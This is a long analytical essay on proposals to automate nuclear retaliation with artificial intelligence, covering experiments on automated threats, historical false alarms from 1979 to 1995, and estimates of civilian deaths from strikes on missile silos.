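O'Brien also worried that the system's data would be unreliable. An adversary has a strong incentive to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis, and once fighting starts it may destroy the satellites and links that supply the real data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that taught itself the board game Go, while admitting that nobody can learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly. O'Brien added that Go players, unlike the system, can see where every stone is. He asked how a system designed to tolerate lost or misleading data would do any better than the people it replaced.

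Horowitz also objected that an algorithm for recognising a nuclear missile attack would have to learn from simulated data, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. In 2024 Lowther and McGiffin replied that the current warning system collects abundant data, which could train algorithms for particular tasks. This is a good answer for tasks such as recognising the heat of a missile launch, because missile tests provide real examples, but it does not help with judging whether several launches during a crisis are a nuclear attack, an exercise or something else.

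In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had turned the proposal into a straw man. He said they expected artificial intelligence to be perfect while accepting that people make mistakes under stress and in groups. He argued that layers of safeguards had helped the United States avoid disaster, and that an automated system would have them too. He also said the technology's limitations might not last. That point looks stronger today because artificial intelligence has improved enormously, although even better algorithms still depend on sensor data.

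The same difficulty affects the rule that several algorithms must agree. Suppose each of three algorithms wrongly reports an attack in 1 out of 1,000 confusing situations. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together in only 1 in a billion of those situations. But if all three analysed the same satellite picture, sunlight that looked like a launch might cause them all to be wrong, and the chance of a shared mistake could be close to 1 in 1,000, so independent sensors would help more than additional algorithms.

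Under this rule, a person steps in only when the machines give conflicting results. Nobody would check a mistake that all the machines made, which is the most dangerous kind. When the results did conflict, someone would have to decide between them in the few minutes that the system was supposed to save. Horowitz thought automation bias would weaken even this check. He warned that the next Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the satellite alarm of 1983 to be false, might not use his judgement, or that there might be no such officer.

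Field also noticed that, unlike Perimeter, the American system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before it fired. In automatic mode, Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to incoming weapons, which would amount to launch on warning without a president who could hesitate. This removes the best argument for a dead hand as a safety device, which is that it lets leaders wait for proof of an attack.

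They could fix this by making the system wait for confirmed explosions and for proof that the president could no longer give orders. But the system would then do little about short warning times, since it would launch only after the attack had landed. In another War on the Rocks article, other analysts draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the weaknesses of warning systems and propose that the president decide only on evidence of an attack.

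O'Brien's last objection was that a computer cannot be held accountable, so it should never make a decision that could kill millions of people. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that the president would be accountable for choosing the responses in advance. Even then, no person would have judged whether a particular attack was real.

Even people who want more artificial intelligence in nuclear command usually don't support letting it launch weapons. In *PONI Live Debate*, at CSIS, a Washington research institute, the speaker who defended its use across almost the entire system made an exception for releasing weapons without human supervision. A paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) rates better communications and decision support as fairly low in risk but says states should avoid automated retaliatory launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the American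 lieutenant general Shanahan (2025) thought the risks of making launch decisions faster or less human probably outweighed the benefits. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build artificial intelligence directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. In 2026 the analysts Michael Depp and Paul Scharre told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon than other applications.

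Some of the harshest reaction to the 2019 article was to its suggestion of a pre-emptive strike policy rather than to the automated system. Peter W. Singer of the New America Foundation told Motherboard that this suggestion stood out for him because it would make it easier for a president to use nuclear weapons first.

### Why a government might automate anyway

Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, examine a more aggressive use of automation, in which a state seizes territory and threatens nuclear war against anyone who interferes. If the target also has nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, carrying out the threat could be suicidal, so the target has good reason to think the leader is bluffing.

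They compare the situation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Governments have long had weaker versions of this tactic, such as making threats in public, putting missiles on high alert or letting junior officers fire. In each case a person must still decide to launch. A computer would launch even if doing so were irrational, unless someone had programmed it to take that into account. Automation might therefore make the threat more believable by removing the person who could back down.

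### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on people in Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons and leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025 and Vladimir Putin is still in power. He threatens to launch "at least one nuclear weapon" against military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

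In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he announced that the response would be completely automated, so that Russian artificial intelligence would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was on.

Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, as a measure of the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should join in crossing it, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross it.

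| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Stated who made the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change |
| Effect on support for crossing the red line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
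| Effect on perceived chance of accidental use | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In Study 1, automation made people more afraid of crossing the line, and the share who strongly opposed crossing it rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, perhaps because Britain has a treaty obligation to defend Estonia or because they thought Putin was bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to provoke a backlash, with more support for military spending and less for giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant difference, probably because any nuclear threat, automated or not, pushed opinion far in that direction.

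The MPs reacted differently. They thought nuclear use almost equally likely whether Putin would decide (38.5 per cent) or the response was automated (39.1 per cent). For accidental use, the figures were 26.3 and 28.2 per cent. Yet they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, and so avoided risking the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

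The first explanation fits another of their results. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the article, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) calculate that the perceived chance of nuclear use accounted for just over a quarter of automation's effect on the public's willingness to cross the line in Study 1. Fear of an unpredictable machine is a plausible explanation for the rest.

The effect on MPs was not large. Nine per cent of the 117 MPs is about ten people. On the full seven-point scale, automation moved their answers by 0.18 points, compared with 0.39 points for making an explicit nuclear threat instead of a vague warning. Each MP read both versions, which makes small differences easier to detect but may have shown them what the researchers were testing. Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies that found little harm from this kind of design. In a later article for a general audience, *Putting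 Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they call the effects meaningful but modest.

The public thought an automated system would make more mistakes and the MPs saw little difference, but neither group had special knowledge of how reliable such a system would be, so their answers cannot show whether it would. Fear of an accident might even be useful to a leader trying to frighten an opponent, because it gives the opponent another reason to back down.

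### Human overrides and credibility

The experiments also bear on whether an automated response should include a human override. An override would let a person stop a mistaken launch, but it would also let a leader back down after making a threat. Automation was supposed to make the threat believable by removing that option.

As an invented example, suppose NATO leaders thought there was a 90 per cent chance that a Russian system would fire if they crossed the line, but a 50 per cent chance that Putin would stop it in time. The chance of a nuclear attack would then be 45 per cent, only a little above the roughly 39 per cent that the MPs gave for a threat under Putin's own control. If NATO leaders thought he would stop it two times in three, the chance would fall to 30 per cent, and the automated threat would be less credible than an ordinary one.

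An automated system might keep some of its advantage even if the leader could override it. An ordinary threat requires the leader to order a launch, whereas this system would launch unless the leader stopped it, perhaps with only a minute or two to act. Shortening that time makes the threat more credible but leaves less time to discover a false alarm. Designers could not solve this by allowing the override only for false alarms, because the system would first have to identify the alarm as false.

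Of the experiments, Study 2 comes closest to testing this. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override and the original wording could have exaggerated the effect. They also removed the matching sentence about Putin from the other version. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer significantly reduced support for crossing the line.

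This is weak evidence that an override would reduce the pressure to back down. Participants in Study 2 still read that the response was completely automated, and nobody told them that Putin could stop it. The two studies also took place five months apart with different participants, so chance could explain the change. The MPs read the softer wording too, and for them automation did reduce support for crossing the line. Researchers would have to tell some participants that an override existed and others that it did not to measure its effect.

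A leader might try to have both advantages by claiming that there was no override while secretly keeping one, an incentive to bluff that Schwartz and Horowitz recognise. A government would be very unlikely to let an adversary inspect the system's code, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a system was on, or even existed. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that if there is any decision leaders would refuse to hand to a computer, it is presumably nuclear launch. Adversaries who agree would doubt a leader's claim to have done so. The experiments removed this doubt by having intelligence agencies confirm that the system was on, so they probably show automated threats at close to their strongest.

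Lowther and McGiffin's system has a different purpose, so it would face less of a conflict between credibility and control. Adversaries might doubt that an American president would survive a nuclear attack or that an order would get through, but few would doubt that a surviving president would be willing to retaliate. An override that worked only while the president was alive and in contact would therefore do little to weaken deterrence, and it could prevent some mistaken launches if there were time to use it. An override would do much more to weaken the threat made by a leader who wants to keep conquered territory in Estonia, because the other side doubts that he is willing to fire at all.

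### Smaller responses and credibility

Schwartz and Horowitz had Putin threaten to launch "at least one" nuclear weapon in their experiments because they thought a threat to launch a massive barrage would be hard to believe. A barrage would probably lead to all-out nuclear war, and everyone knows that Russia would suffer terribly in such a war. A smaller strike would be less obviously suicidal.

This reasoning works best for a leader who must order the strike. Once an automated system is on, the size of the strike no longer affects whether it is launched. The leader's reluctance matters earlier, in the decision to switch the system on. An adversary may find it easier to believe that a leader has switched on a system that would fire one small weapon than one that would fire the whole arsenal. So a limit on size might make an automated threat more believable, unlike an override, which gives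 the leader a way to back down. But the adversary would have less to fear if the system did fire.

Schwartz and Horowitz did not vary the yield or the type of target, so their experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, or whether people would take a limited automated threat more or less seriously. The threat specified "at least one" with no maximum, and it covered both military and civilian targets. The description of Russia's arsenal mentioned both high-yield and lower-yield weapons. One participant could therefore have imagined a small explosion at an air base while another imagined the destruction of London.

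If limits made leaders more willing to switch such a system on, this could undo part of the limits' benefit. Suppose restricting the response to one small weapon on a remote military target cut the deaths from a mistaken launch by 90 per cent, but made leaders ten times as likely to turn the system on in a crisis. If the system were equally error-prone whenever it was on, the expected number of direct deaths from mistaken launches would stay the same, but mistaken launches would be ten times as frequent. Each one could also start a larger war.

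## Four false alarms and the checks that stopped them

A mistaken launch starts with a false warning, whether a machine, a bunker crew or a president makes the decision. The best-documented false warnings are American ones from 1979 and 1980, because Congress investigated them and the government later declassified its memos. The evidence for the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 comes mostly from interviews and the press.

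Most false warnings were routine. When American sensors detected something that might be a missile, duty officers at four command posts compared their data in a phone call called a missile display conference. If they could not rule out a threat, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The last step, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, plus 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Officers held four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months, and had never held a missile attack conference.

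### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, the display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The data came from an attack scenario that NORAD was using to test its computers. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. More than 200 of the missiles seemed to come from submarines, so the first might have landed within about ten minutes.

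Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data both directly and through NORAD's computers, and within a minute they noticed that the two did not match. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles. In less than six minutes, a threat assessment conference concluded that the warning was false. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from when the test data appeared.

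A second source of information, which had not passed through the same computer, exposed the error. The size of the attack would not have exposed it, because the scenario simulated the kind of all-out strike that American officers expected.

Popular accounts get several details wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the story that a technician mistakenly inserted a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, since the test data moved into the live display for reasons nobody fully explained. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Another Union of Concerned Scientists page describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, but according to Brown's memo, no nuclear force went on higher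 alert. NORAD did send up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, but he was writing secretly to his own president and admitted other mistakes in the memo.

According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. This is probably a mistake, because according to the Air Force page, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that no attack was under way.

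### June 1980: a faulty chip

Seven months later, a fault developed in the equipment that sent NORAD's conclusions to the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so officers there saw nothing wrong.

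At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. His staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Another Brown memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), reports that 12 minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference and then a threat assessment conference. The second conference led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. The incident lasted 33 minutes.

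Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for concluding within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The last two clues were partly luck, since in 1979 the displays at every command post had shown the same convincing picture.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the error, and on 6 June it recurred. Engineers had installed a software fix to catch bad messages, but the fix missed this one, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

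Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs both incidents minute by minute. Podvig is less impressed with how people performed than Senators Hart and Goldwater were. On 3 June, NORAD reported that all was clear about three minutes after the first warning, yet the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference about 20 minutes later. Hart and Goldwater explained this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that too generous and thinks the officers were following their checklists. On 6 June, Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended, although everyone knew the system was producing errors. He concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little if the procedures assume that an attack could come at any minute.

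Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country was "in no way" close to nuclear war. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the false warnings as nearly causing an international crisis, and GAO officials later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, and sending the bomber to attack would have required a series of further orders, but the Soviet Union might have noticed the preparations and begun its own. After the 1979 alarm, Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. When reporters asked whether the American and Soviet warning systems could set each other off, an American defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good.

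Of these warnings, the one that came closest to reaching Carter may have been one that went to Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, recalled Brzezinski telling him that his military assistant, William Odom, called at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he wanted confirmation before calling Carter. Odom called again and said there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

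The National Security Archive's 2012 account places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places them on 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that false alarm began before 3 a.m., the reported numbers are close to the 200 and 2,020 on the displays, and it lasted long enough for three phone calls. If Gates's story is accurate, the adviser who would have woken the president believed the warning for several minutes after NORAD had reported that its sensors were clear.

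### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet early-warning satellites. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system that year to extend the warning time from about 15 minutes to 30. Petrov's computers reported one American missile launch, then four more.

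Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite looked at the American missile fields from a low angle so that it would see missiles against a dark background. That night, the satellite, an air base in Montana and the sun happened to line up. High clouds over the base could then have reflected enough infrared sunlight to look like a missile's exhaust. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would have counted further launches. Their explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently adding a satellite the following year to watch the same fields from a very different angle.

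Petrov thought the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles, so he phoned his superiors and told them that the alarm was false. Investigators later tried to blame him for the incident, and he believed they did so to avoid admitting that the satellites had flaws.

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* probably goes too far in suggesting that Petrov's decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody had ordered him to. At least three higher command centres, the last at the General Staff, would have assessed the warning before anyone decided how to respond. Petrov's account suggests that they were already calling him for information, so the computer may well have sent them the warning automatically.

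It is less certain what those commanders would have done with a confirmed warning. Podvig said in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Korobushin's account suggests that they might have fired sooner, but even he expected radar to confirm an attack first, and there were no missiles for radar to detect. Petrov's judgement therefore probably spared his superiors several frightening minutes of waiting for the radars. He still needed courage to contradict the computer, and he could not have known whether anyone above him would catch the mistake.

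### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, its path resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch a month earlier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but the notice never reached the radar crew. A Russian newspaper later reported that the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather.

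This time the sensor had detected a real rocket, and the mistake was in identifying it. Petrov's reasoning would not have settled whether it was an attack, because Russian officers had considered the possibility that an attack could begin with a single missile exploding at high altitude to blind their radars.

Officers at the radar station told the newspaper Izvestia that they quickly saw the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and posed no danger to Russia. Russian satellites provided a second check. According to the Nuclear Museum, they still watched the American land-based missile fields around the clock, so Boris Yeltsin could probably have seen that no full-scale attack was under way.

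Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* says that the world narrowly avoided nuclear war. The former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov wrote that the warning did activate the briefcase automatically, but that the alert ended within minutes and reportedly never reached the launch crews. Podvig doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Russian journalists pointed to two possible motives: Yeltsin's wish to look strong during the war in Chechnya, and the wish of the officers who ran the warning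 system to avoid a takeover by the missile forces.

Neither Sokov nor Podvig describes any preparation to launch, so the claim that Yeltsin had minutes to decide whether to destroy the United States rests on weak evidence. The failure to pass on Norway's notice was real, however, and avoidable.

Governments have released much less about military false alarms since then. The best-known recent failure was in public alerting. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. The military had detected no launch.

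### What a fixed rule would have done

None of the four alarms went to a system that could launch by itself, but one can still ask whether simple automatic rules would have triggered a launch, given what the displays and sensors showed.

| Launch if… | 1979 | 1980 | 1983 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the warning computers report any attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| they report at least 100 missiles | Yes | Yes | No | No |
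| two kinds of sensor detect the same attack | No | No | No | No |
| sensors detect nuclear explosions on home soil | No | No | No | No |

The second rule is a crude version of Petrov's reasoning. It works when a fault produces a few stray signals, but fails when a false alarm shows an attack as large as a real one.

A strict two-sensor rule would have rejected all four false alarms, and in June 1980 it would have kept bomber crews from starting their engines. So these cases do not show that people are always better than rules at recognising a false alarm. In 1979 and 1980, people mostly did what a good rule would have done, sometimes more slowly. But somebody would have had to choose the right rule in advance and connect it to the right data. If a machine had read NORAD's messages instead of the sensor data, the fourth rule might have failed on 3 June, when the Pentagon's display showed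 220 missiles as having already landed. A vote among several displays would have failed in 1979, because they all showed the same test data.

Even when two sensors confirm a launch, it may not be an attack. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. The missiles were real, so a second sensor would only have confirmed the launch. Early tracking of one missile gave a range of possible impact points that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. Officers held a threat assessment conference until they knew where the missiles would land.

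Waiting for the second sensor also takes time, and a missile launched from a submarine leaves the least. On 3 October 1979, part of an old rocket falling out of orbit appeared on radar as a submarine missile off Oregon. The Pentagon phoned Colonel Odom at four in the morning. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he describes wondering how to use the "four or five minutes" he had left. Proposals to lengthen the decision time are meant to relieve this pressure.

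Capping yield or restricting targets to purely military sites would not have changed any answer in the table. The test data, the faulty chip, the sunlight and the research rocket would have produced the same warnings whatever weapons were available for a response. These limits would have mattered only after a mistaken launch, by determining what the weapons destroyed. By then the other country would have been under real attack, and its satellites and radars would have correctly detected the incoming missiles.

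Plans for small strikes are meant to make a nuclear response less destructive, but they could also weaken one of the checks that keep an opponent from launching by mistake, because false alarms would be harder to dismiss. Petrov dismissed a warning of five missiles because he thought the United States would never attack with so few. If he had believed that American plans included firing a handful of low-yield warheads at Soviet bases, the warning would have seemed much more plausible.

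### Whether better sensors or AI would help

Engineers fixed much of what went wrong. The Soviet Union began watching the American missile fields from two angles, so at least one view should always be free of the reflections that probably caused the satellite's false alarm in 1983. NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, and stopped using attack warnings to test its communication lines. It also gave its officers a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command told its controllers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

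These repairs dealt with errors that had already happened. Brown told Carter that engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert. GAO thought the errors of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable, but added that no system could be built to cover all exceptions.

Artificial intelligence might catch some errors that nobody has thought to list, by comparing many sources and detecting conflicts between them. It might have helped in 1983, by recognising the alignment of the sun and the satellite, or in 1995, by identifying the rocket sooner. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were right, so interpreting their data better would not have prevented either false alarm. A separate program that compared the displays with the sensors might have exposed both within seconds, without needing to be very intelligent.

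Such a system has no real nuclear missile attack to learn from, which is the problem Horowitz raised. The thousands of display conferences in 1979 and 1980 provide examples only of harmless events. Developers therefore have to invent the attacks, and the system can learn from them only what the developers think an enemy would do. Realistic simulations are also dangerous, since the false attack of 1979 was itself a simulation.

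Testing is just as hard. If a system's false warnings of an all-out attack came at a steady average rate, n years without one would give 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly rate was below about 3/n. Showing that the system would produce fewer than one such warning per century would therefore take about 300 years without an error. Simulations would be much faster, but developers could simulate only the problems they had thought of.

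Podvig also worries about what happens when officers doubt the result. In 1980, Strategic Air Command could phone NORAD and ask whether the numbers on its display were real. If the display had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI program, and NORAD did not know how the program had reached it, the call might not have resolved the officers' doubt.

More accurate warnings would also change how people react to the remaining alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack came on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If a warning system never missed an attack but gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. If AI made false alarms 100 times rarer, about half of all alarms would be real. Officials would then have good reason to take each alarm more seriously, and would get less practice at recognising false ones. The risk of a mistaken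 launch would still fall unless they became 100 times as likely to act on a false alarm. If they had acted on one false alarm in 1,000, for example, they would have to act on one in ten to cancel out the improvement. An automated response would act on every false alarm, so even with the better system it would launch by mistake about once every 270 years.

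## Civilian deaths from strikes limited to military targets

The harm from a mistaken launch depends on which weapons are launched and where they explode. A government could try to reduce that harm in advance by aiming its response only at military targets. Missile silos are the most isolated of these targets, usually in thinly populated areas. But estimates published since 1974 of the harm from attacks on silos and other nuclear bases have ranged from about 15,000 casualties to 34 million deaths.

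Most of these studies model a deliberate Soviet or Russian attack on the United States, but fallout from a mistaken strike of similar size would spread in the same way.

### Schlesinger's low figures

In his annual report to Congress in March 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger said the United States needed nuclear options "other than suicide or surrender" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, 2006). He wanted the president to be able to answer a limited Soviet attack with selected strikes, mainly on military installations. His argument depended on a limited nuclear war killing far fewer people than an all-out one, and senators asked him how many it would kill.

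Accounts of Schlesinger's answer differ. *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986) quotes him as saying he meant casualties of 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000. *Limited Nuclear War* (Drell and von Hippel, 1976) reports "hundreds of thousands" from testimony on the same day. The physicist Frank von Hippel co-wrote both accounts. The lower figure is cited to a page of the hearing record, so Schlesinger very probably gave it, though he may have mentioned both. He never explained where the lower figure came from.

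In September Schlesinger returned with computer calculations from the Pentagon. About 800,000 people would die if the Soviet Union fired a one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) warhead at each of the 1,054 American silos and if people had extensive civil defence and used it. Schlesinger rounded this to about a million, and put the deaths from an attack on bomber bases at about 500,000. He compared these figures with the 95 to 100 million Americans he expected to die in an all-out attack.

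Some senators still doubted him, and the Office of Technology Assessment convened a panel of experts to check the numbers. In February 1975 the panel, which included the physicist Sidney Drell, reported that the estimates were substantially too low. It noted that the Pentagon had not modelled an attack designed to destroy as many missiles as possible, though an enemy starting a nuclear war would presumably attempt one.

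The panel and its members questioned four assumptions in particular:

- **Yield and number of warheads.** The Pentagon had assumed only one warhead per silo, when a determined attacker would use two, or larger ones.
- **Burst height.** By the Pentagon's own calculations, fallout from an attack on the silos could kill four times as many people with surface bursts as with airbursts.
- **Weather.** In one of the modelled attacks, typical March winds caused three times as many casualties as typical June winds, because they carried the fallout over different cities.
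- **Shelter.** The Pentagon assumed that about 60 per cent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area and that people would stay sheltered for 30 days. Halving the protection raised the number of deaths by more than half.

The shelter assumption was especially hard to defend. Drell and von Hippel looked at a 1962 civil defence plan that would have required training about one adult in five to run the shelters, operate communications and measure radiation. The government never carried out the plan.

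The Pentagon ran its model again and reported the results in July 1975. This time it also estimated how many silos each attack would destroy.

| Attack on the United States | Deaths | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| One 1-megaton warhead per silo (September 1974 estimate) | 0.8 million | No estimate |
| Two 550-kiloton warheads per silo | 5.6 million | 42% |
| Two 3-megaton warheads per silo | 18.3 million | 80% |
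| Two 1-megaton surface bursts per silo, plus strikes on bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% |

The last three estimates assume March winds and somewhat worse shelter than the first, so the larger attacks explain only part of the increase. Deaths in the table also rise faster than the number of silos destroyed. The lighter of the two silo-only attacks from 1975 would destroy about 440 silos and kill about 12,600 people for each one. The heavier attack would destroy about 840 silos and kill nearly 22,000 people for each one, and more than 200 American missiles would survive.

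Drell and von Hippel concluded that a strike with few civilian casualties would achieve little militarily, while one that did appreciable damage to American forces would kill millions. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee credited the review with "substantially improved" Pentagon analyses, in a letter reproduced in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*.

### How a strike on a silo kills people in a distant city

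Fallout would cause most of the civilian deaths from an attack on silos, while the blast would cause relatively few. Drell and von Hippel estimated that debris from a one-megaton surface burst would rise about eight miles, and that the larger particles might take eight hours to come down. In a typical wind of 20 miles per hour, they would land about 160 miles away.

If the fission products from one megaton of fission spread evenly over 1,000 square miles, a person standing outdoors ten hours after the explosion would absorb about 250 rems an hour. A rem is a unit of the biological effect of radiation. A dose of about 450 rems within a few days kills roughly half of the people who receive it, and two hours outdoors would be enough to reach that dose.

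The radiation weakens quickly at first. For every tenfold increase in time since the explosion, the dose rate falls about sixteenfold. In this example it would fall to 15 rems an hour after four days and about one after 40 days. Shelter therefore helps most in the first days, but people who leave it after four days and remain in the area would still be exposed to 40 per cent of the total dose.

Analysts describe a shelter by its protection factor. A factor of 3, roughly that of the ground floor of a house, means a third of the radiation gets in. A basement with earth piled over its windows might have a factor of 20. It would cut 60 rems an hour to 3, and the people inside would have a good chance of surviving. If the level outside were 600 rems an hour, they would receive 30 rems an hour and would probably die.

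A strike on missile silos can kill civilians hundreds of miles away. Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri had 150 silos in the 1970s. If two one-megaton warheads exploded at ground level at each silo, a 20-mile-an-hour wind would extend the zone in which half the people indoors would die to the border between Illinois and Indiana. A 60-mile-an-hour wind, which is not unusual at high altitude, would extend it to Virginia, and the zone would cover about 2 per cent of the continental United States. Whiteman was one of six bases for the main type of missile.

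### Later estimates

In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the government's studies of attacks on silos and found estimates ranging from 2 to 20 million deaths in the first 30 days. The range came from uncertainty about how the weapons would explode, what the weather would be and where people would shelter, so the office did not try to decide which estimate was right. It considered figures below 8 to 10 million quite optimistic.

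Also striking bomber and submarine bases, many of which are close to cities, would certainly kill more people, other things being equal. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that this affected the death toll no more than the size of the weapons, the share of surface bursts or the weather did. A policy that limits only the type of target therefore leaves out factors that matter at least as much. Although planners can choose the weapons, they have no control over the wind, which the study noted nobody could accurately predict even just after an attack.

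In 1986, Daugherty and colleagues produced a higher estimate of 13 to 34 million deaths. They assumed an attack with almost 3,000 warheads on 1,215 targets, including silos, bomber bases, naval bases, weapons stores and command posts. They described their model as the first of its kind outside government, where most such work was classified.

The low end of their range is close to the high end of the Pentagon's for 1975, and they explain why:

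- They included command posts, weapons stores and extra naval ports that the Pentagon had mostly left out. These accounted for a large share of the deaths.
- The Pentagon assumed that a dose of 450 units would kill half the people exposed to it. Research on Hiroshima and on Marshall Islanders suggested that less might be enough, especially for people who were also injured, hungry or cold. Daugherty and colleagues tried 250 and 350 as well.
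- They counted deaths from cancer, which the Pentagon had ignored.
- They tried a newer model of fire. The standard method takes the death rate at Hiroshima for a given blast pressure and applies it to larger bombs. The physicist Theodore Postol argued that a megaton-sized explosion over a city would start fires that merged into one, and that people in the middle could not get out in time.

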